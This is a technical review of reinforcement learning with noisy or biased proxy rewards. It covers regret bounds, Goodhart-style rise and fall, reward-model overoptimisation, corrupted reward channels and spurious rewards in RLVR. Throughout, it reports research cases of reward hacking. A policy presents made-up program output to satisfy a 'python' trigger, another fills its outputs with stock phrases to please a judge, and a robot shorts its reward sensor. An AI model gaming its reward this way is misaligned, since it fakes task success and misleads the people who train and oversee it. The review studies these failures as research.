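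To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they use a small language model to recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. Both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and the forward one converged faster and remained stable under heavier noise. Its most striking result was a score of 31.2, against 20.4 without correction, when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also reduced accuracy outside mathematics. In one run, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

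A developer who already has a second checker could also use it to repair the rewards directly. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which uses a small model to recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejects. It gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. These experiments are not directly comparable with Cai and colleagues', but rechecking does not require the errors to be random. Both of Cai and colleagues' corrections assume that the error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. When the reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

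## Biased proxy rewards that a policy can exploit

A policy can learn to trigger the errors of a biased proxy reward, which it cannot do with random errors. The damage ranges from almost nothing to the loss of every skill the policy had, and the proxy's error rate before training is a poor predictor of its severity.

### The worst-case bound

Suppose the proxy reward $\hat r$ is never more than $e$ away from the target reward $r$, for any action in any state. Discounted over an endless episode, the errors add up to at most $e(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = e/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy's proxy return $\hat V$ is within that distance of its target return:

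$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the target reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the proxy. We can split the target return lost by choosing $\hat\pi$ into three parts:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = [V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)] + [\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)] + [\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)]$$

The middle part is zero or negative, because no policy beats $\hat\pi$ under the proxy. The other two are each at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

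$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If $e$ is 0.05, the loss is at most $0.1/0.01 = 10$.

A loss that large can occur. Suppose a policy chooses one of two jobs and then repeats it forever. Job A has a target reward of 0.600 per step and job B has 0.501. If the proxy is 0.05 too low for A and 0.05 too high for B, the proxy rewards are 0.550 and 0.551, so the policy chooses B and loses 9.9.

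In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) proved a similar guarantee for errors in a value function, which estimates the best return obtainable from each state. As stated in the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a policy that acts on value estimates within $\alpha$ of the truth loses at most $2\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$.

These guarantees require a small worst-case error, which many real proxies don't have. If a right-or-wrong verifier accepts even one wrong answer, $e$ is 1 and the bound exceeds the highest possible return. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming that the maximum error is small, but rejected the assumption because all their examples violate it. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon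 and repeatedly hitting the same targets, even though it lost every race.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers can rarely measure a proxy's largest error. They usually know its average error on a test set, which can be tiny even when the trained policy is terrible. Suppose a policy can give 1,000 different responses. The proxy scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these has a reward of 0.9. The last response has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1. If the test set contains each response equally often, the average error is 0.001. Training then moves the policy to the one response that the proxy scores incorrectly, so the average error on the policy's responses is 1 and its true reward is 0.9 lower than that of the best response.

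Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a small loss, but that for any fixed average error, some data distributions still allow a large loss.

The two results are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on how well the test data cover the policy's options. If every state and action makes up at least a share $p_{\min}$ of the test data and the average error is $\delta$, no single error can exceed $\delta/p_{\min}$, so

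$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\delta}{p_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

In the example, $p_{\min}$ is 0.001, so an average error of 0.001 allows a single error of 1. To guarantee that no error exceeds 0.05, the average would have to be below 0.00005. A language model can produce far more than 1,000 responses, which makes $p_{\min}$ practically zero and the guarantee useless.

### Why the target reward rises and then falls

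Training on a biased proxy often helps at first. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the improvement can later reverse. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

Their explanation uses the occupancy measure, which lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

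$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a), \qquad V_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The second formula gives the policy's return under any reward $R$. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, and each reward function is a direction in that space. These points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. Training on a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction within the polytope.

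Part of a reward vector may have no effect on how policies rank, because it points in a direction in which no policy can move. Potential-based shaping adds only such a part. Karwowski and colleagues remove this part from both the proxy and target rewards, then measure the angle between what remains. At 0 degrees the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the target does, and at 180 degrees it reverses that ranking.

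Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, as policy gradient methods roughly do. Inside the solid, this is the proxy's direction, and the target return also rises if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the target's. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and continue along the surface. The new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the target's, in which case the target return falls while the proxy return keeps rising.

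A one-step task with three actions is enough to show this, because its occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. The target rewards are 1.0, 0.7 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1.0, 1.2 and 0. The angle between them is about 26 degrees.

| Stage of training | Action probabilities | Proxy return | Target return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Action 3 eliminated | 0.45, 0.55, 0 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
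| Proxy optimum | 0, 1, 0 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

Action 3 is bad under both rewards, so the policy improves until it stops taking action 3. After that, the only way to raise the proxy return is to replace action 1 with action 2, which lowers the target return. In larger tasks, the policy's path can change direction many times. Each unit of movement along the path also raises the proxy return by less than the one before, and Karwowski and colleagues showed that this makes a fall in the target return more likely late in training.

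To estimate how often the target return rises and then falls, they generated small grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, random MDPs and tree-shaped tasks. In each run they drew two random reward functions, used one as the target and blended the other into it to create ten proxies. The target return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. That figure includes small falls and depends on the choice of random rewards, so it is probably a poor estimate of how often an engineer's proxy would fail.

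### A rule for stopping early

If developers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, they can stop before any fall. Suppose a training step moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction. Some target reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would fall during this step if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Since $\cos\varphi$ is the step's proxy gain per unit distance, as a fraction of the fastest possible gain, developers can check the condition without knowing the target reward. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

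$$\frac{V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

where $M R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy reward without the component that no policy can affect. In the example, $\sin 26°$ is 0.44. Replacing action 1 with action 2 raises the proxy return at only 16% of the initial rate, so training stops at the second stage, where the target return is 0.84.

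The rule prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any target within $\theta$ would fall, even if most would have kept rising. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, the same rule would have stopped training at 1.11 instead of 1.20. The rule lost less reward when $\theta$ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential, which seems right, since four in five of their data points had no fall to prevent.

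The rule also fails if the true angle is larger than the assumed $\theta$, and the policy can then do as badly as it would with no rule. Developers can estimate the angle from expert judgments or other target data. Computing the exact path is harder because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, and even the experiments used an approximation.

### Experiments with larger policies and learned rewards

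*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) showed that more capable policies can do worse on the target reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic response and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. For five of the proxies, the target reward fell as they made the policy more capable, usually by giving it a larger neural network. In four of those five cases, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly.

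In one traffic task, the target was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Policies with small networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway. Policies with larger networks learned to stop it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. The average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the stopped car never arrived. The target reward also fell in the other tasks, even though only this one had a negative correlation between the two rewards and the others had a positive one.

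Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target, trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of responses, and then optimised language models against the proxies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the target reward closely followed

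$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets developers optimise further before the target reward falls. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better target scores. Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and target scores.

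Independent random noise with a normal distribution could not have caused this fall. If the proxy score is a normally distributed target reward $X$ plus independent normal noise $Z$, Gao and colleagues showed that each extra point of proxy score adds

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of target reward on average. That is always positive, so the target reward would rise more slowly but would never turn down. The errors of their proxy models must have depended on the response or had a different distribution.

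In a follow-up with a 70-billion-parameter target model, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Increasing $K$ beyond about $\log M$ therefore brings no further gain. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

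### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled experiments on exploitable errors in RLVR. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, they added known errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using new questions at every step. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier.

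They added random errors at rates of 20% and 50%, along with several kinds of systematic error:

- One verifier rejected correct answers that used the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula, and another rejected correct answers written in English.
- Some verifiers accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one.
- Others accepted any response containing a trigger word, such as "python" or "Certainly".

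The table gives accuracy on new questions after training, with one attempt per question.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
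| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed training. The effect may have been more than a delay for OLMo3-7B with 50% random false negatives, which after 500 steps was still 13.5 points below its result with a perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected a particular format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally.

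They even coped with the verifier that rejected English, which at first rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words.

When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Accuracy levelled off instead of falling because approximate arithmetic is still useful.

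The gains at the plateaus are smaller than they appear in the table. Qwen3-1.7B already scored 53.3% before any training when sampled with less randomness, so a plateau at 64.3% is a modest gain of 11 points.

**Collapse.** The two trigger words had very different effects because each was associated with different behavior. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still solved the problem as before, but one that learned to mention "python" wrote a short program and presented made-up output as the result of running it. In one case it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637. The verifier rewarded the whole response, so training reinforced the made-up output along with the word.

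The Youden index analysis covers only random errors and would not have predicted this. The "python" verifier never rejects a correct answer, so $J = 1 - \rho^+$ cannot be negative, and the analysis would predict slower learning or no learning, but not a reversal.

### Which triggers cause a collapse

To find out what separates the harmless triggers from the dangerous ones, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

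$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give response $y_i$. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. They calculated this for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo3-7B's initial responses. They then ran training about 60 times, each time with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show the pattern:

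| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final target reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. For example, the model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out, and training proceeded almost as if the verifier were perfect.

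Egashira and colleagues say the rare phrases disappeared because a perfect verifier would not have reinforced them, but this can't be the whole explanation. The flawed verifier accepted every response containing the phrase, so such a response never had a below-average reward, and training on it could not have discouraged the phrase. The decline must have come from updates on other responses, perhaps because the model was learning a style of correct solution that didn't include the phrase.

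The initial error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. "Reason step by" and "to the result" were about equally common at the start, yet one run collapsed and the other reached 0.68. Egashira and colleagues also made the verifier that accepted approximate answers stricter, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The stricter verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training against it gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that one-sided errors push the model towards systematic over- or underestimates.

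The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger at all. A model that can get 90% of its answers right gains little from a trigger that works half the time. But this doesn't explain why the models didn't learn to exploit it early on, when they were right only 20% of the time.

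The outcome also depends on the starting model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did not harm it. But it collapsed under most of the verifiers that accepted approximate answers, possibly because it could already produce nearly correct answers and gained little reward by improving them. The effects of combined errors are even harder to predict. When a verifier rejected English and accepted "Certainly", Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and never used the trigger, while OLMo3-7B collapsed.

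The main results held across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. They all come from one arithmetic task with artificial errors, but natural verifiers can cause the same kind of failure. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model judge that tended to accept typical opening phrases. After that run, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". They also point out that no theory yet covers exploitable errors the way the $J$ analysis covers random ones.

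### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

A program that compares answers perfectly still gives wrong rewards if the reference answer is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang studied the case where the wrong reference answers are the model's own mistakes. This can happen when developers save money by having a model label the data.

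Earlier work had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from wrong labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels used as wrong and excluded 16.4% of the data because those answers were right. After training on the remaining 12,769 problems with wrong labels, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

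The model's average training reward was 149% higher with these labels than with correct ones, because it already tended to make the mistakes they rewarded. Its responses also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. When allowed several attempts at each problem, the model scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

This is much milder than the collapse under the "python" verifier, even though every label was wrong. On the training problems, the verifier rejected every correct answer and accepted some wrong ones, so $J$ was negative. The $J$ analysis would therefore predict that the model loses its ability to solve those problems, but on new problems, with one attempt each, it did slightly better than before training.

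This is probably because a wrong label rewards one wrong answer to one question, which the policy can't reuse elsewhere, whereas a trigger such as "python" works on every question. Gupta and Joshi therefore class these labels as errors that the policy cannot exploit. That reasonably describes the effect on new problems, but the high training reward shows that the policy exploited the labels it was trained on.

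The model may have learned mainly to format its answers, since rewarding the correct format alone gave about the same scores. Labels chosen at random from the whole numbers up to 1,000 did far more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy.

Human labelling errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Two years of model improvements might not fix this, since the largest models tested also benefited from correct labels.

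### Why a policy cannot find the errors by itself

Everitt and colleagues proved that even a careful learner cannot identify false rewards and ignore them without further information. In their model, a corruption function can change the target reward in each state before the agent observes it. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

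The proof pairs every possible world whose target reward is $R(s)$, between 0 and 1, with one whose target reward is $1-R(s)$. The corruption also differs, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves identically in the two worlds, and over $t$ steps its two target returns add up to $t$. If it earns 80 out of 100 in one world, it earns 20 in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if any reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. The robot's observations are the same whether the shower reward is false or the reward for baking cakes is false and the shower really is the best place to be.

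Limiting the corruption does not by itself solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues constructed tasks in which at most two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful and the agent can move freely. An agent that knows all this and tries to maximise the target reward can still lose $1-1/n$ out of a possible 1 per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, so it loses 0.99 per step when there are 100 such states.

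The difficulty is that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. A corrupt state can therefore report a high reward without anything to contradict it. The solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the entire target reward function provided that, for every state, at least one of two conditions holds:

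- The agent can observe the state's reward from a state known to be safe.
- The agent can observe it from more than $2q$ different states, so that a majority vote must be right.

The agent's average loss per step then falls to zero over time. One source of decoupled feedback is careful human evaluation of selected situations, done where the corruption cannot affect it.

For a verifier, the first condition resembles having an expert grade some of the responses it has accepted, including those with suspicious triggers. The second resembles using at least three checkers when no more than one can be wrong about the same response. Adding more language models as judges may not meet the second condition, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

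## Why policies sometimes succeed with wrong rewards

Policies trained on constant, random or even negated rewards sometimes perform about as well as policies trained on the target reward. Such rewards cannot have taught them the task. Their success usually comes from how people collected and edited the data in offline reinforcement learning, and mostly from what the model learned before reinforcement learning began in the case of language models.

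### Pessimism and the survival instinct

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed set of recorded transitions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated target reward. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms (ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer). The main tests used 15 datasets from the D4RL benchmark, featuring simulated robots that hop, walk or run, and 15 Meta-World robot-arm tasks.

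The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. Its target reward is one point for every step upright, plus the robot's speed, minus a little for effort. The negated reward therefore penalises staying upright, so an ordinary learner should fall over at once. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that ATAC's policies lasted. "Cloning" means imitating the recordings.

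| Recordings | In the data | Cloning | Target reward | Target reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 22 | 93 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 457 | 541 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, many policies | 197 | 345 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Walker, random actions | 20 | 81 | 228 | 189 | 231 | 150 | 215 |
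| Walker, mediocre policy | 840 | 895 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |

Pessimism explains this success. An offline algorithm has no evidence about actions missing from its data, and a naive estimate can greatly overstate their value. Pessimistic algorithms therefore assume that these actions turn out badly. Because the value of each action includes the discounted value of what follows, a recorded action also looks bad if it leads to a dead end 50 steps later. Unlike cloning, which doesn't look ahead in this way, a pessimistic algorithm learns a policy that stays where it has recordings for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

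A small example shows how this can outweigh a negated reward. Suppose one recorded route ends in a fall after 50 steps, another continues forever, and the negated reward is −1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$. The endless route is worth $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$. The route to the fall costs only 39.5, so a learner that believes nothing happens after a fall will choose to fall. Now suppose the recording simply stops before the fall, and the algorithm values whatever comes next at −200. The shorter route is then worth

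$$-39.5 + 0.99^{50} \times (-200) \approx -160$$

and the policy prefers to stay upright.

The example also shows why Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the hopper and walker data before training on wrong rewards. With the falls left in, a policy can stay within the data by falling. But deleting them gives the algorithm information about the task, because somebody has to know which transitions are falls. It also changes the comparison with the target reward. On the hopper data from random actions, the negated reward appears to beat the target reward by 959 steps to 79, but deleting the falls without changing the reward raises the target reward's result to 567.

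Li and colleagues also used the target reward for tuning, although the policies never trained on it. They tried up to four settings for each algorithm, mostly to vary its pessimism, and kept the one with the best target score for each dataset and each wrong reward.

### What the data must contain

Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, which is to maximise the proxy return without leaving the data. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which action $a$ follows state $s$. Their theorem guarantees a good policy if the data meet two conditions. One is that they cover everything the best policy does:

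$$\sup_{s,a} \frac{\eta^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} < \infty$$

where $\eta^{\pi^*}$ is the best policy's occupancy measure. The other is a "positive bias" in the data. Every policy $\pi$ that comes within $\delta$ of solving the constrained problem, under any of the proxy rewards in question, must satisfy

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) \le \varepsilon + O(\delta)$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. With enough data and pessimism, the algorithm then loses little more than $\varepsilon$.

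The positive-bias condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires that any policy that stays in the data and does well on the proxy also does well on the target. The theorem is still useful because it gives developers a property to look for in a dataset. The condition holds if an optimal policy produced all the recordings, because acting optimally is then the only way to stay within them. It can also hold for poor recordings if the longer ones are better. The hopper data have this length bias because an episode stops when the robot falls.

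Wrong rewards fail when the data lack such a bias. Runs of the half-cheetah, a running robot, never end early, so every recording lasts 1,000 steps and survival doesn't indicate quality. Except on expert recordings, half-cheetah policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recordings or cloning. When the data mixed mediocre and expert runs, the results got worse as the reward moved further from the target.

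Varied data also makes wrong rewards more harmful. The recordings from many policies contain many ways to stay upright, some of them slow, and training on them with wrong rewards generally gave lower scores than training with the target reward. More varied data normally helps offline learning because it widens the choice of policies, but when the reward is wrong, that choice also includes more bad policies that training could favor.

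Wrong rewards did not cause every failure in these experiments. On the walker, CQL trained on the mediocre policy's data lasted 87 to 322 steps with wrong rewards, compared with 991 with the target reward. But with the target reward and the falls deleted, it lasted only 130 steps. Deleting the falls seems to have made CQL fail, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of wrong rewards.

In the robot-arm tasks, ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat cloning with wrong rewards, although both did worse than cloning on a few tasks even with the right reward. Each dataset had 10 recordings from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added. The length bias here comes from a flag that Li and colleagues added, which marks a successful ending as a state that lasts forever, while failed recordings stop after 500 steps. Without the flag, every recording has the same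 length, and the data generally have no positive bias. As with the deleted falls, the data still contained information about success when the rewards did not.

A bias in the data can also be harmful. Li and colleagues warn that if staying within the data leads a policy away from the intended behaviour, even the right reward may not correct the policy.

### Filling in missing rewards with zeros

Datasets in which only some transitions have reward labels are a more common problem than completely wrong rewards. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues give every unlabelled transition a reward of zero. If the target reward is never negative, zero is the lowest possible label, so the error can only make a policy look worse than it is.

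This makes zero labels surprisingly safe. Let $\hat V$ be the return computed with the zeros, $\hat\pi$ the best policy under $\hat V$, and $\pi_L$ the best policy that stays within the labelled data. Discarding the unlabelled data would give $\pi_L$. If the labels are right and the data plentiful,

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi_L) = V(\pi_L)$$

so the policy trained with zeros is at least as good as the one trained without the unlabelled data. It can be much better, because a pessimistic algorithm avoids anything it has no data about. Suppose a laboratory's few labelled recordings of block stacking all start with the block already in the gripper, and its old unlabelled recordings show the arm reaching for blocks. Zero is the right reward for reaching, and without those recordings the policy has no known way to get hold of a block.

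The cost appears when the same action in the same state occurs both with and without a label. The zeros then dilute the real rewards, and the last equality no longer holds. Suppose an action truly succeeds with probability $q$, and the data contain $n$ labelled attempts and a very large number labelled zero. The estimated success rate falls to almost nothing, for a squared error of about $q^2$. Discarding the zeros leaves an average squared error of $q(1-q)/n$ from the small sample. The zeros are therefore less harmful when

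$$q < \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With ten labelled attempts, this means a success rate below about 9%. Filling in zeros makes sense when successes are rare in the unlabelled data or when those data include routes missing from the labelled data. Discarding the unlabelled data is better when labels are plentiful and the unlabelled data contain many successes. Neural networks generalise between similar states, so the dilution also affects states that are similar but not identical.

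Li and colleagues' zero-reward runs are the extreme case because they use no labels. $\hat V$ is zero for every policy that stays in the data, so the inequality guarantees nothing and performance depends entirely on the bias in the data.

### Spurious rewards in language models

Language models trained with RLVR generate their own responses, so no fixed dataset constrains them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found large gains from rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with GRPO. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows its gains in percentage points on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, a harder school competition.

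| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The random reward is the strangest of these because its Youden index is zero, so the expected update should be zero too. Yet rewarding 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses at random eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, with 16 responses to each of 64 problems, only about one problem per step had any response that earned a reward.

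The wrong answers were the model's most common mistakes. Shao and colleagues suggest that some may have been close to the right answer. Others may actually have been right, since Zhu and Kang found right answers among labels of this kind when they rechecked them.

The results did not carry over to other model families. Shao and colleagues trained ten models, and the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse under spurious rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved when rewarded for wrong answers and under the box reward, but not reliably under coin-flip rewards.

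The low starting score explains part of the gain from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Coin-flip rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat the score the model reaches with a few worked examples in its prompt. The 21.4-point gain therefore partly reflects how badly the default prompt suited the model, but this does not explain why training on random rewards would correct for a bad prompt.

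### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues first offered clipping as a conjecture, and their 2026 revision presents it as the explanation. GRPO samples a batch of responses and then makes several updates on it, eight in this experiment. Let $w$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch began. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Clipping ignores a positive advantage once $w$ exceeds 1.2 and a negative one once $w$ falls below 0.8. Without clipping, the positive and negative advantages of a random reward cancel on average. With it, the expected gradient is

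$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}[g(w)\,\nabla_\theta w], \qquad g(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & w < 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.8 \le w \le 1.2 \\ -1 & w > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the average size of the positive advantages times their frequency.

When a token's probability drifts too far from its old value, the gradient pushes it back, but unevenly. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, which is impossible, so it can only be pushed up. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once it reaches 0.024. Common tokens can therefore drift up freely while rare ones cannot, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

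One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct. Shao and colleagues give several accuracy figures for responses without code, and the one consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4% is 28%. When the model was trained with random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose to as much as 95.6%.

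If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, the switch to code would have raised the total to

$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28\% \approx 59\%$$

a gain of 10 points, or about half of what Shao and colleagues measured. The calculation is rough, because the model may have been using code on the easier problems. An intervention gives a similar picture. Forcing every response to begin with a promise to use Python raised the score by 15 points, and the same sentence lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score by 28.6 points.

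Shao and colleagues rewarded any response that contained the word "python", and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. The model's responses with code were better than its other responses, so training it to write code more often helped. Egashira and colleagues' "python" verifier rewarded the same word but destroyed two models' ability to do arithmetic.

But writing code cannot be the only useful behavior. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the box reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before.

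Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable gain over 650 steps, and token probabilities stayed about level. This direct test supports the clipping explanation, but two of the three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth. With the third, training became so erratic that some runs improved a great deal by chance.

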